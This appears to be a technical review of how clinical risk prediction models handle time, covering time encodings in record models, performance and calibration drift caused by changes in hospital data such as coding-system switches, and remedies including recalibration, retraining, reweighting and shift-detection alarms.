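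*FoMoH* (2025) compares how pretrained record models represent time. Some add the patient's age or a time stamp to each event, others insert special tokens for the gaps between events, and a Llama-type language model receives only the order of events. *EveryQuery* (2026) sets each event's position by the hours elapsed. A network can work out the day of the stay from the admission event and the gaps or hours that follow, but it has to learn to do so.

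In the most careful comparison, giving a network explicit times as well as the order of events helped little. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on the records of about two million patients at a children's hospital in Toronto, then fitted a logistic regression on the network's output for each of 74 tasks. Compared with order alone, using the patient's age in days as each event's position raised the AUROC by 0.003 on average. Adding tokens for the time gaps between events lowered it by 0.003, perhaps because they break up the sequence. When the pretrained networks were applied to MIMIC-IV, the choice between the two time encodings made no significant difference.

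Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, reached a similar result with transformers trained directly on MIMIC-IV. Each event's input included the time since the previous event. Removing this time lowered the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.820 for death in hospital, from 0.785 to 0.780 for death in intensive care, and by 0.001 for both death after discharge and readmission. None of these drops was significant over ten training runs. More elaborate time encodings did no better. Removing the measured values lowered the AUROC by about 0.03 for death in hospital and death in intensive care.

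*Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. Its network adjusts the weight between two events with a polynomial function of the time between them. In its ablation study, which removes one component at a time, this mechanism accounted for most of the network's strong performance. But the task is disease prediction, and the spacing of events may matter more over a long history than in the first day of a hospital stay.

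None of these experiments tests whether the effect of a measurement changes between the first and the tenth day. Guo and colleagues made nearly all their predictions at midnight on the day of admission, so a signal for the day of the stay couldn't help because it was the same for every patient. Al Attrach and colleagues encode the time between events, but their two hospital outcomes concern the first 24 hours. Their results show that the order of events carries most of the useful information about time early in a stay, but not whether this holds in the second week.

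Krähenmann and colleagues come closest to the right design because their network receives the hours from admission to each measurement, encoded as waves with periods from two hours to 30 days. They pretrain on windows from any part of the stay, so the shared parameters are also trained on data from late days. But for the prediction tasks, they used only the first 48 hours.

### Are more data and a time input enough?

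The case for constant parameters is strong when data are plentiful. In the artificial test, the LSTM's error disappeared once it had enough records, and a time encoding captured most of the mixLSTM's advantage in predicting death. A single network with a time input is also simpler to build and maintain. No published study seems to have compared a network with a time encoding to one with time-specific parameters on a dataset larger than MIMIC-III. The claim that more data removes the need for special architectures is therefore plausible but untested for long stays.

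A dataset can have many patients but few late cases. In the large Japanese registry, fewer than one patient in 100 was still in intensive care on day 28. Many studies are also small. Krähenmann and colleagues cite a review in which the median machine-learning study in intensive care analysed about 488 patients. MIMIC-III has few cases of respiratory failure and shock, and for these outcomes a time input did not reliably help the LSTM. The mixLSTM did best on both, though the intervals are wide.

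A longer history doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. For predictions repeated through the stay, *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021) gave deep networks the whole record, up to a week in five-minute steps, and gave older methods only the current values. The deep networks gained nothing from the extra history. If networks make poor use of a long record, an LSTM may also struggle to track elapsed time over a week, so it would be safer to supply the time as an input. A neural network isn't always needed. In *Updating mortality risk estimation in intensive care units*, a penalised regression on values from 12-hour slots had an AUROC of 0.789, and a network that combined convolutional and LSTM layers had 0.780.

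Pretraining offers a compromise that needs few cases from late in the stay. Guo and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and fitted only a regression on the 768 numbers it produces for each patient. A hospital could fit that regression with shared weights and a penalised adjustment for each period of the stay, as in the *C. difficile* model. Only this last layer would change over the stay, and the network's millions of parameters would remain fixed. Suresh and colleagues used similar partial sharing across types of patient.

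A mixLSTM would need some changes before it could cover a long stay. It learns a separate mixing coefficient for each step, so a 30-day stay in hourly steps would need 720 of them for each cell, and few patients would be left to fit the last ones. It also has no coefficient for an hour beyond the longest stay in the training data. With two cells, one could replace the list with a curve such as

λₜ = σ(a + b ln t)

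which has only two numbers to learn and gives a value for any hour. The curve changes quickly at first and slowly later, which fits the large early variation in the MIMIC-III results. It would miss a change that began in the second week, so an analyst should compare it with a more flexible curve on patients who stayed that long.

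## What changes while a dataset is being collected?

Hospital datasets often take ten years or more to collect, and over that time the patients, the treatments and the software all change. These changes can affect a model even if it always makes its prediction on the same day of the stay. In most of the studies that measured the effect, models kept ranking patients well for years while their predicted risks drifted away from the observed frequencies. The largest drops in AUROC came when a hospital changed how it recorded its data.

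### Sources of change

The mix of patients can change quickly. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) covers 227,087 heart operations in the United Kingdom between 2012 and 2019. The proportions of planned, urgent and emergency operations changed sharply between November and December 2017, and again between June and July 2018.

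Better treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same measurements, which is a conditional shift. Hong Kong's public hospitals have used APACHE IV, an American score that predicts death from first-day measurements, since 2007. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score overestimated deaths there from 2008 to 2018 because care had advanced. Some of the error may also come from using an American score in another country.

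The meaning of a recorded outcome can also change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study of models at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany, excludes the specialist centre's data from before 2017 as probably mislabelled. The centre recorded much less delirium (acute confusion) before it made an effort to recognise the condition. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) give the example of cancer screening. If screening starts at 45 instead of 50, doctors will find cancers in people aged 45 to 50 that an older model is likely to miss.

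Changes in coding systems and software can alter the record even when the patients stay the same. In 2015, American hospitals replaced ICD-9, a classification of diagnoses and procedures, with ICD-10, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data replaced its CareVue charting system with MetaVision. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*). Records can also change without new software, as in 2004, when staff at the same hospital suddenly began recording one blood pressure item much more often.

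An epidemic can change the patients, their treatment and their records at the same time. Ji and colleagues describe a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital that began to give spurious warnings in April 2020, as COVID-19 changed which patients were admitted, and the hospital had to switch it off.

### Why a random split hides these changes

Most studies assign patients to the training and test sets at random. Both sets then include admissions from every year in about the same proportions, so the model is never tested on a year missing from its training data. A time-ordered split uses earlier admissions for training and later ones for testing, just as a hospital applies a model trained on past patients to new ones.

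When the charting system changed, the item number for heart rate changed to 220045. In a random split, thousands of training patients have each number, so a random forest can learn to use both. But a model trained only on admissions before the switch has no training data for item 220045, so it treats heart rate as missing for every later patient.

The public versions of MIMIC have shifted dates, so researchers can't use them to make an exact time-ordered split. MIMIC-IV gives three-year bands, but in MIMIC-III the main clue to the true date is which charting system holds a patient's measurements. Nestor and colleagues got special permission to use the real admission years in MIMIC-III. They predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays, each at least 36 hours long.

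A random forest that used the original item numbers had an AUROC of 0.82 with random splits, but averaged 0.76 when it was retrained every year on all earlier admissions and tested on the next year's patients. Most published results on MIMIC-III use random splits, so they may be too optimistic by a similar amount if the models depend on the original item numbers.

A time-ordered split still can't show by itself that a model is out of date. The later patients may simply be harder to rank, as happens over a hospital stay when the patients with a clear outlook leave. Ji and colleagues therefore train one model on last year's data and another on this year's, and test both on this year's patients. They count a temporal shift only if

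φ(this year's model, this year's patients) − φ(last year's model, this year's patients) > 0

where φ is any measure of accuracy for which higher is better. A harder mix of patients affects both terms, so it largely cancels out.

### A new charting system

Nestor and colleagues also tested a version of the data in which clinical experts had combined the 181 laboratory and vital-sign items into 68 groups. For example, both item numbers for heart rate went into one group, and three ways of measuring glucose went into another. The table shows the results for predicting death in intensive care, for models retrained each year on all earlier data. The largest drop is the difference between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

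| Model | Average AUROC, original items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, original items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network designed for missing data | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest's drop of 0.29 coincided with the switch to MetaVision. Grouping changes the labels on the measurements but not the patients or their care, so most of that drop must come from the new item numbers. The remaining 0.06 could reflect changes in patients or treatment, imperfect grouping, or chance, since the measure is the worst result from several years.

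Retraining every year didn't prevent the drop in performance. When the model first made predictions for patients in the new system, none of its training data used the new item numbers, and afterwards only a few years' worth did. Most of the models recovered slowly. The GRU-D network began to recover after about two years of new data.

For the grouped items, the random forest's AUROC was 0.86 with random splits and 0.85 with time-ordered splits. Ten years of change in patients and treatment therefore had little effect on how well the model ranked patients.

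### A new set of diagnosis codes

The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 is the main change in the MIMIC-IV data that Fernández-Narro and colleagues analysed. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, 2.9% of which ended in death in hospital. The inputs were characteristics such as age and sex, and yes-or-no variables for broad chapters of diagnosis and procedure codes. The researchers merged the matching chapters of ICD-9 and ICD-10 to reduce the effect of the switch.

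Their method compares whole years of data without training any model:

1. Compress the 61 input variables into three summary dimensions.
2. Estimate how each year's admissions are distributed over those dimensions.
3. Calculate how dissimilar the distributions are for every pair of years.
4. Place the years as points on a map, so that the distance between two points reflects their dissimilarity.
5. Group the points into clusters.

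The map had two clusters, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2019. The researchers also trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each year's admissions, and tested every model on held-out patients from all 12 years. Models generally did best on patients from the same coding era as their training data. The death rate was stable, so it can't explain this pattern.

The change in codes seems to have caused both a covariate shift and a conditional shift, even after chapters were merged. Some procedures moved between chapters, so the "Cardiovascular system" chapter became less common and "Imaging" more common. These moves can also change the risk of death among patients with a code from a given chapter.

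The researchers then applied the same mapping and clustering to the accuracy results and compared the two sets of clusters. For the random forest's recall, the clusters were 2008 to 2013 and 2014 to 2019, so 11 of the 12 years fell in the same cluster as in the data. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a match at least this close would arise by chance, gave a P value of 0.02. The random forest's other measures had P values of 0.02 or 0.03, as did nearly all of gradient boosting's.

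These P values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as unrelated, although neighbouring years resemble each other. If each method split the years into an early and a late block at a random point, the two splits would be at most a year apart in 31 of the 121 possible combinations (26%). The data and the models' accuracy clearly changed at around the same time, but the test can't show that the codes were responsible rather than something else that changed in those years.

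The hospital changed codes in 2015, but the researchers set the dividing line at 2014 because the assigned admission years may be off by one. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year bands. The three summary dimensions kept only 15.16% of the variance, so the map could miss changes in the rest, although a different compression method produced the same two groups of years.

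The inputs also limit how far the result applies. The models used no vital signs or laboratory results, and they used the codes for the whole admission, many of which a hospital assigns only after discharge. A change of coding system should harm a model like this much more than one that relies mainly on measurements.

### Slow change over a decade

Zhao and colleagues tested a model that relies mainly on measurements, using data from 107,653 intensive care admissions to 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. The inputs came from the patient's history and the first 24 hours of care. They trained a separate version of the model on each admission year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients admitted in 2018.

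The model trained on 2008 data had the lowest AUROC, 0.852. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest, 0.881, and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878. Using data that were ten years old instead of one lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The average error in predicting length of stay was 2.72 days with 2008 data and 2.62 days with 2017 data. Age, the Glasgow Coma Scale and urine output had the most influence on the mortality predictions, and the meaning of these variables is unlikely to change much over ten years.

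Random cross-validation on all the years gave a higher AUROC, 0.907, but the difference doesn't isolate the effect of time because those models had more than eight times as much training data as a single year supplies. Zhao and colleagues measured only the AUROC of the ten mortality models, so the models' predicted risks may have drifted more than their AUROC did.

Dong and colleagues found a small decline over a shorter period. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The outcome was death in hospital, which followed 2.8% of operations. Straight lines fitted to the AUROC over time imply these declines over the 27 months:

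| Model | AUROC at the start | Decline over 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.839 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.843 | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | 0.025 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | 0.038 |

The study reports P values below 0.0001 for these trends, but the evidence is much weaker. An average month had about 2,600 operations and 70 deaths, which gives its AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03. By this estimate, only the neural network's decline comes close to statistical significance. The 1,000 bootstrap results seem to have been counted as separate measurements. For example, the study gives an interval of 0.728 to 0.729 for a combined score whose bootstrap standard deviation is 0.005, but the interval should run from about 0.718 to 0.738.

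The combined score is the geometric mean of five measures, including the AUROC and a measure of calibration. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"* (2024), a reviewer objected that the score is hard to interpret because the five measures describe entirely different aspects of performance. The reviewer also questioned whether the drift was clinically significant.

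### Calibration drift

Several studies have found that calibration deteriorates while the AUROC stays about the same. Davis and colleagues (2017), cited by Nestor and colleagues, followed models of hospital-acquired kidney injury through nine years of changing care. The models largely maintained their performance, but several types lost calibration. A related Vanderbilt University thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of model for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days, using admissions to American veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well but lost calibration, though random forests and neural networks lost less than regressions.

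A model's calibration can worsen when the rate of the outcome it predicts changes. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the records of 1.1 million patients in England to study models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. They trained the models on records up to 2000 and tested them on patients from 2000 to 2010. Only the rate of new heart failure changed substantially over the years, and calibration deteriorated most for heart failure.

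The AUROC of every model fell too, and by more as the gap between training and testing grew. Li and colleagues suggest that a conditional shift may be responsible, because the distributions of most predictors hardly changed. They measured this with the population stability index, which adds up

(p − q) × ln(p / q)

over the categories of a predictor, where p and q are a category's shares in the two periods. They regarded values below 0.1 as insubstantial, which is a lenient limit. If the share of smokers fell from 30% to 20%, the index would be only 0.05. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in the patients that the index rated as minor.

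The German study shows how stable an AUROC can look while a model's alerts become more frequent. These are the results at the community hospital, where the models trained on data from 2009 to 2017:

| Condition | Share of patients with the condition, 2018 and 2021 | Share with an alert, 2018 and 2021 | AUROC, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% | 0.905, 0.907 |
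| Delirium | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% | 0.976, 0.962 |
| Sepsis | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% | 0.963, 0.956 |

The hospital would have had about seven sepsis alerts for each patient with sepsis in 2018 and about ten in 2021. The researchers found no statistically significant changes in AUROC or in net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, and concluded that the models were as useful as before. But staff would have had to deal with nearly 50% more sepsis alerts. The study scored each patient at discharge, using the whole record, so the high AUROCs don't show how well the models would work as early warnings.

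Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the specialist centre, but not for kidney injury at either. Kidney injury was much more common than the other two, so the researchers repeated its analysis with fewer patients and then with a lower incidence, and calibration remained stable both times. They suspect the difference comes from how they identified the outcomes. They used laboratory criteria, which rarely change, for kidney injury, and discharge codes, which depend on coding practice, for delirium and sepsis.

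The sharpest contrast between ranking and calibration comes from *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2026), a small Chinese study. Its model was trained on 650 patients from January 2023 to March 2024, then tested separately on 278 randomly chosen patients from the same period and 152 patients from the next five months.

| Measure | Random test set | Next five months |
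|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |

For the later patients, the predictions were much too extreme and, on average, too high. If the slope and the intercept come from the same regression, patients with a predicted risk of 90% had a true risk of about 51%. The confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.45 to 0.79, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few patients. A random split would have hidden the problem.

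Neither the outcome rate nor any of the model's six predictors differed significantly between the two periods. This would fit a conditional shift, but a comparison with 152 patients could miss moderate changes. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities are not ready to guide decisions about individual patients.

The British heart surgery study is an exception, because the AUROC seemed to fall while calibration barely changed. Dong and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed risk, which was only 0.003 to 0.004 for the four models in the table above. But most of their patients had very low risk, and an average over all patients can hide large errors among the few at high risk.

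### Which changes do the most harm?

Changes in how a hospital records its data seem to harm performance most, at least when a model depends directly on item numbers or codes. The switch to MetaVision lowered a random forest's AUROC by 0.29, whereas ten years of gradual change in Hong Kong lowered AUROC by less than 0.03. These results come from different hospitals and models, but Nestor and colleagues found the same contrast within one hospital when they grouped the items.

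*Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment. Their calibration deteriorated earlier than their AUROC, and by more. This deterioration was more strongly associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which variables were available than with patient demographics or the outcome rate. These associations may not be causal, since a struggling hospital might have both late data and a different mix of patients.

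The evidence on epidemics is mixed. The pandemic made Michigan's sepsis alert unusable, but the German researchers found no surge in alerts that they could link to COVID-19. Alerts at the community hospital had begun to rise before 2020, and those at the specialist centre stayed stable.

Changes from one year to the next are usually too small to matter for patients as a whole. Ji and colleagues compared successive years from 2015 to 2020 for 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. They used insurance claims for more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The model from the later year did better across all patients by a statistically and clinically significant margin in only 9.7% of the 1,010 comparisons. Small changes can still add up over ten years, which a comparison of successive years can't show.

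In 93.0% of the comparisons, however, the newer model was better for some group of patients. Each group was tested on held-out data, so chance alone doesn't explain the figure. But the groups were found by searching for patients on whom the older model does worse, and the search can use the outcome itself to define a group. A hospital doesn't know the outcome when it makes a prediction, so it couldn't always tell in advance which patients were affected.

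## Which methods help with change over the collection period?

Over the years, a model's calibration usually worsens before its ability to rank patients by risk does, so the simplest fix, correcting the predicted risks without changing the model, is often enough. If the ranking has also worsened, the hospital has to retrain the model. In most tests, ordinary retraining has done about as well as algorithms designed for temporal shift.

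### Recalibration

To recalibrate a model, an analyst takes recent patients with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression whose only input is the model's own prediction:

corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The intercept a raises or lowers every predicted risk, and the slope b pulls the predictions together or spreads them out. For the Chinese model of thirst after surgery, the correction estimated from later patients would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 12%. The simplest version estimates only a and keeps b at 1, which is right when a disease causes the predictors and only its prevalence has changed.

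Recalibration doesn't change the AUROC, since the patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive. It also can't correct wrong weights. In the worked example with acute severity and frailty, recalibrating the pooled model on late patients would move all its predictions to between 11% and 13%. The average would be right, but the model would barely distinguish patients whose true risk is 4% from those whose true risk is 20%.

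Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to counter temporal shift. Calibration had deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it, but only three of the 12 that measured how well the models ranked patients found a decline. All three used data from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC. Seven studies tried recalibration, which restored calibration but often didn't improve the ranking. Refitting the whole model often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. Bayesian updating, which starts from the old weights and adjusts them using data from recent patients, was no better.

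One method in the review compares leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it, then picks the simplest option that performs statistically as well as the more complex ones. It recommended more complex updates when calibration had deteriorated further or when more data from recent patients were available.

A correction for miscalibration can last for years. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2016 to predict death in hospital for those still in intensive care after 48 hours. Only 13.1% of patients died, but the training batches contained about as many deaths as survivors. Balancing the batches this way multiplies the predicted odds of death by roughly 6.6, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about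 42%. This miscalibration came from the training procedure, not from temporal shift.

Uddin and colleagues estimated a and b on other patients from the same years and applied the correction unchanged to later ones. The AUROC was 0.878 in held-out patients from 2008 to 2016, 0.900 in patients from 2017 to 2019 and 0.896 in those from 2020 to 2022. Calibration slopes stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, and the average predicted risk stayed close to the death rate, even though the death rate had risen to 15.1% in the last period. The inputs were mainly vital signs and laboratory results, which a new set of diagnosis codes doesn't affect. The same correction worked less well in 205 other American hospitals, where a calibration slope of 0.72 meant the predictions were too extreme.

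### Retraining on all past data or a recent window

When the weights are out of date, the analyst has to decide how far back the new training data should go, which is again a trade-off between bias and variance.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) introduces a testing framework for this question, called EMDOT. At each point in a dataset's history, it trains a model only on the data available by then and tests it on every later period. It compares training on all past data with training on the latest four periods, which are months for the COVID-19 datasets and years for the others. It also trains on a random sample of all past data, the same size as the recent window, to separate the effect of sample size from that of recency.

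| Data | Period | Records | Better training data as the model aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after breast or lung cancer | 1975–2013 | 919,718 | All past data |
| Survival after colon cancer | 1975–2013 | 254,112 | Little difference |
| Deaths from COVID-19, United States | 2020–2022 | 941,140 | Recent window |
| Deaths from COVID-19, one Pennsylvania provider | 2020–2022 | 35,293 | All past data |
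| Deaths in intensive care, MIMIC-IV | 2009–2020 | 53,050 | All past data |
| Deaths on the liver transplant list | 2005–2017 | 143,709 | All past data |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 2010–2018 | 376,204 | All past data |

The recent window performed best only on the national COVID-19 data, which had the most records, had few inputs and covered a fast-changing disease. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a simple model had already learned all it could from a sample of that size, so using newer patients helped more than adding patients. In the last four rows of the table, a random sample of the past did about as well as a recent window of the same size, so the full history's advantage there probably came from having more patients.

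In MIMIC-IV and the transplant and X-ray data, training on only the recent window matched or slightly beat training on the full history for patients from the final training year, but did worse for later patients. Even a hospital that retrains every January uses each model on patients from the year after its training data ends, so the full history seems the better default.

Training on a long history also protects against the loss of variables. The American cancer registries introduced a set of variables on the extent of the disease in 1983, replaced it in 1988 and dropped the replacement in 2003. For lung cancer, the AUROC jumped when each new set was introduced. Models trained on a recent window depended on the newest variables and lost accuracy when the registries dropped them, while models trained on the full history could still use older ones.

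Simpler models also lost less performance as they aged in the cancer data. A neural network had the highest or joint-highest AUROC on random splits, but logistic regression overtook it once the models were four years old for lung cancer, five for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer.

### Reweighting older patients

After an abrupt change, a hospital has many patients from before it and few from after. Reweighting keeps the older patients in the training data but gives more weight to those who resemble the new ones. If 10% of older patients and 50% of new patients have some feature, older patients with the feature get a weight of 5 and those without it get 0.56. These unequal weights make the model's estimates noisier. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², 1,000 older patients with these weights provide as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

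Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023, *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*) studied the US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. They used insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure or stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. A network trained on patients up to 2013 lost accuracy gradually, then abruptly in the last three months of 2015, even though they had translated the old codes into new ones.

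The method learns a weight for each patient from before the switch, so that the weighted frequencies of diagnosis codes match those of the three months after it. It also matches the two groups on a neural network's internal summaries of patients' histories, which reflect the order of visits as well as the codes.

Weighting raised the AUPRC of all six networks tested on patients from 2016 onwards, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. The predictions were also weak. The best AUPRC at 360 days was 0.597, where chance is 0.5 because Lee and colleagues paired each patient who developed the disease with one who did not. The unweighted networks trained only on older patients, so the gain may come from using any recent data rather than from the weights.

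Reweighting corrects for covariate shift, but a new coding system can also change what a code means. The recorded frequency of chronic ischaemic heart disease roughly doubled after the switch. If the disease was no more common, many of the patients given the code after the switch would not have received it under the old system. Giving extra weight to earlier patients with the code would then train the model on people unlike many of those who later received it.

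Training only on patients from after the switch worked much worse than also including the reweighted older patients. With three months of data, the AUROCs across the six tasks were 0.53 to 0.62 without the older patients and 0.61 to 0.73 with them.

### Algorithms that look for stable relations

Domain generalisation treats each period as a separate "domain" and looks for relations that hold in all of them, in the hope that they will also hold in the next. Domain adaptation also uses recent patients whose outcomes are not yet known. Many of these algorithms add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

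prediction error + λ × difference between periods

Correlation alignment, maximum mean discrepancy and adversarial learning measure the difference between periods by comparing how the network represents or scores patients from each. They don't need outcomes for this, so they can use data from new patients immediately. Invariant risk minimisation penalises the network if the best final layer would differ between periods. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to whichever period has the largest error.

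*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares all five with plain training in MIMIC-IV. The researchers divided the patients into four groups by year: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, a network predicted one of four outcomes: death in hospital within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, a ventilator within 24 hours, or sepsis within seven days. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting and averaged the results.

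Networks trained on 2008–2010 and never updated fell furthest behind on sepsis and long stays. For sepsis in 2017–2019, their AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of networks trained on patients from those years (confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The researchers also translated the sepsis results into numbers for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%:

| Training patients | Test patients | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
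|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial learning on 1,500 recent patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The outdated model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its original test. Plain retraining on data up to 2016 reduced missed cases to below the original number and cut the extra false alarms from seven to four. Adversarial learning gave almost the same result.

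On the other outcomes, too, the special algorithms were no more robust than plain retraining. Some did slightly better and others slightly worse. When the researchers tuned λ on patients from 2014 to 2016, they mostly got small values that hardly affected training, and larger values didn't help.

Retraining still left a performance gap. Networks trained on 2017–2019 data had AUROCs up to 0.071 higher than those trained on 2008–2016 data, with less than half as many patients, though they were not always better at predicting death and ventilation. A hospital couldn't have trained these networks in advance. The result qualifies EMDOT's finding that a long training history works better on MIMIC-IV, because EMDOT tested only deaths in intensive care. For sepsis or long stays, recent data may be more useful.

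Penalizing a network for representing the periods differently can make its predictions worse. If sepsis becomes twice as common, for example, the network should represent more patients as septic, but the penalty discourages this. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from two methods of this type, which changed the AUPRC by between −0.001 and 0.010.

### Pretraining on a large archive

Pretraining takes more resources because it requires a large archive of records and the computing power to train a network on it. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Stanford records to predict the medical codes of a patient's next day from all the earlier days. They then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to the 800 numbers it produced for each patient. They compared this with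 a logistic regression on simple indicators of which codes, drugs and abnormal results appeared in a patient's record.

Both approaches were trained on data from 2009 to 2012 and tested on patients up to 2021. The table shows how far the AUROC fell from its level in the training years.

| Outcome | Test years | Simple indicators | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 2013–2021, average of two periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
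| Move to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The pretrained network's performance declined less over time for long stays and intensive care, but more for readmission. It had the higher AUROC for every outcome except readmission, even in the training years, but its calibration was sometimes worse. Its pretraining data also ended in 2012, so the advantage can't come from data on newer patients. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues suggest that learning how codes relate to one another gives a more stable picture of the patient than the individual codes do.

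The transformer version improved further in 2020 and 2021 as the pretraining set grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. However, the largest set included data up to 2019 and the smallest stopped in 2012, so some of the gain may come from more recent data.

### Updating when an alarm goes off

A hospital can also monitor its data continuously and update the model only when the data change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated this using data from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their LSTM predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

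Deaths are rare and take time to occur, so a fall in accuracy would take a long time to measure. The alarm compares the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones, and tests whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. It went off when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Those changes lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test did not trigger it. The alarm detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

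An alarm of this type misses a change in risk when the mix of patients and their measurements stay the same, because the model's predictions also stay the same. The thirst model may be an example, since its calibration became much worse without a detectable change in any predictor. An alarm can also go off after a harmless change in the mix of patients. For both reasons, it works best alongside a regular check of predictions against outcomes.

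Subasri and colleagues simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by the alarm worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days or no updates at all. Training for too long on recent patients made the network overfit and forget what it had learned earlier.

The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. That would require the unchanged model to have had an AUROC of 0.56 or less, but the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups reported. The figure is probably an error or on another scale. The team also seems to have tuned the updating settings on the same 18 months it used to measure the gain, which would make the result too optimistic.

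### How platform trials adjust for the enrolment period

Trial statisticians face the same problem in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and can add new treatments while running. Control patients enrolled before a treatment was added could make its comparison more precise, but their care may have been different from that of later patients.

Suppose a trial starts with a control group and treatment A, and treatment B joins in the second period. General care improves between the periods, and B has no effect:

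| Group | Death rate, first period | Death rate, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment A | 25% | 15% |
| Treatment B | | 20% |

Pooling equal numbers of controls from both periods gives a death rate of 25%, so B seems to save five lives per 100 patients. The usual remedy is to include the enrolment period in the regression:

expected death rate = period effect + treatment effect

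The earlier controls now help only through treatment A, which ran in both periods. In the first period, A lowered the death rate by five points. Adding five points to A's 15% death rate in the second period gives an indirect estimate of 20% for the controls in that period. The model combines this estimate with their observed rate, and the estimated effect of B is then zero, as it should be. If all groups are the same size and equally variable, the indirect estimate reduces the variance of B's estimated effect by only an eighth.

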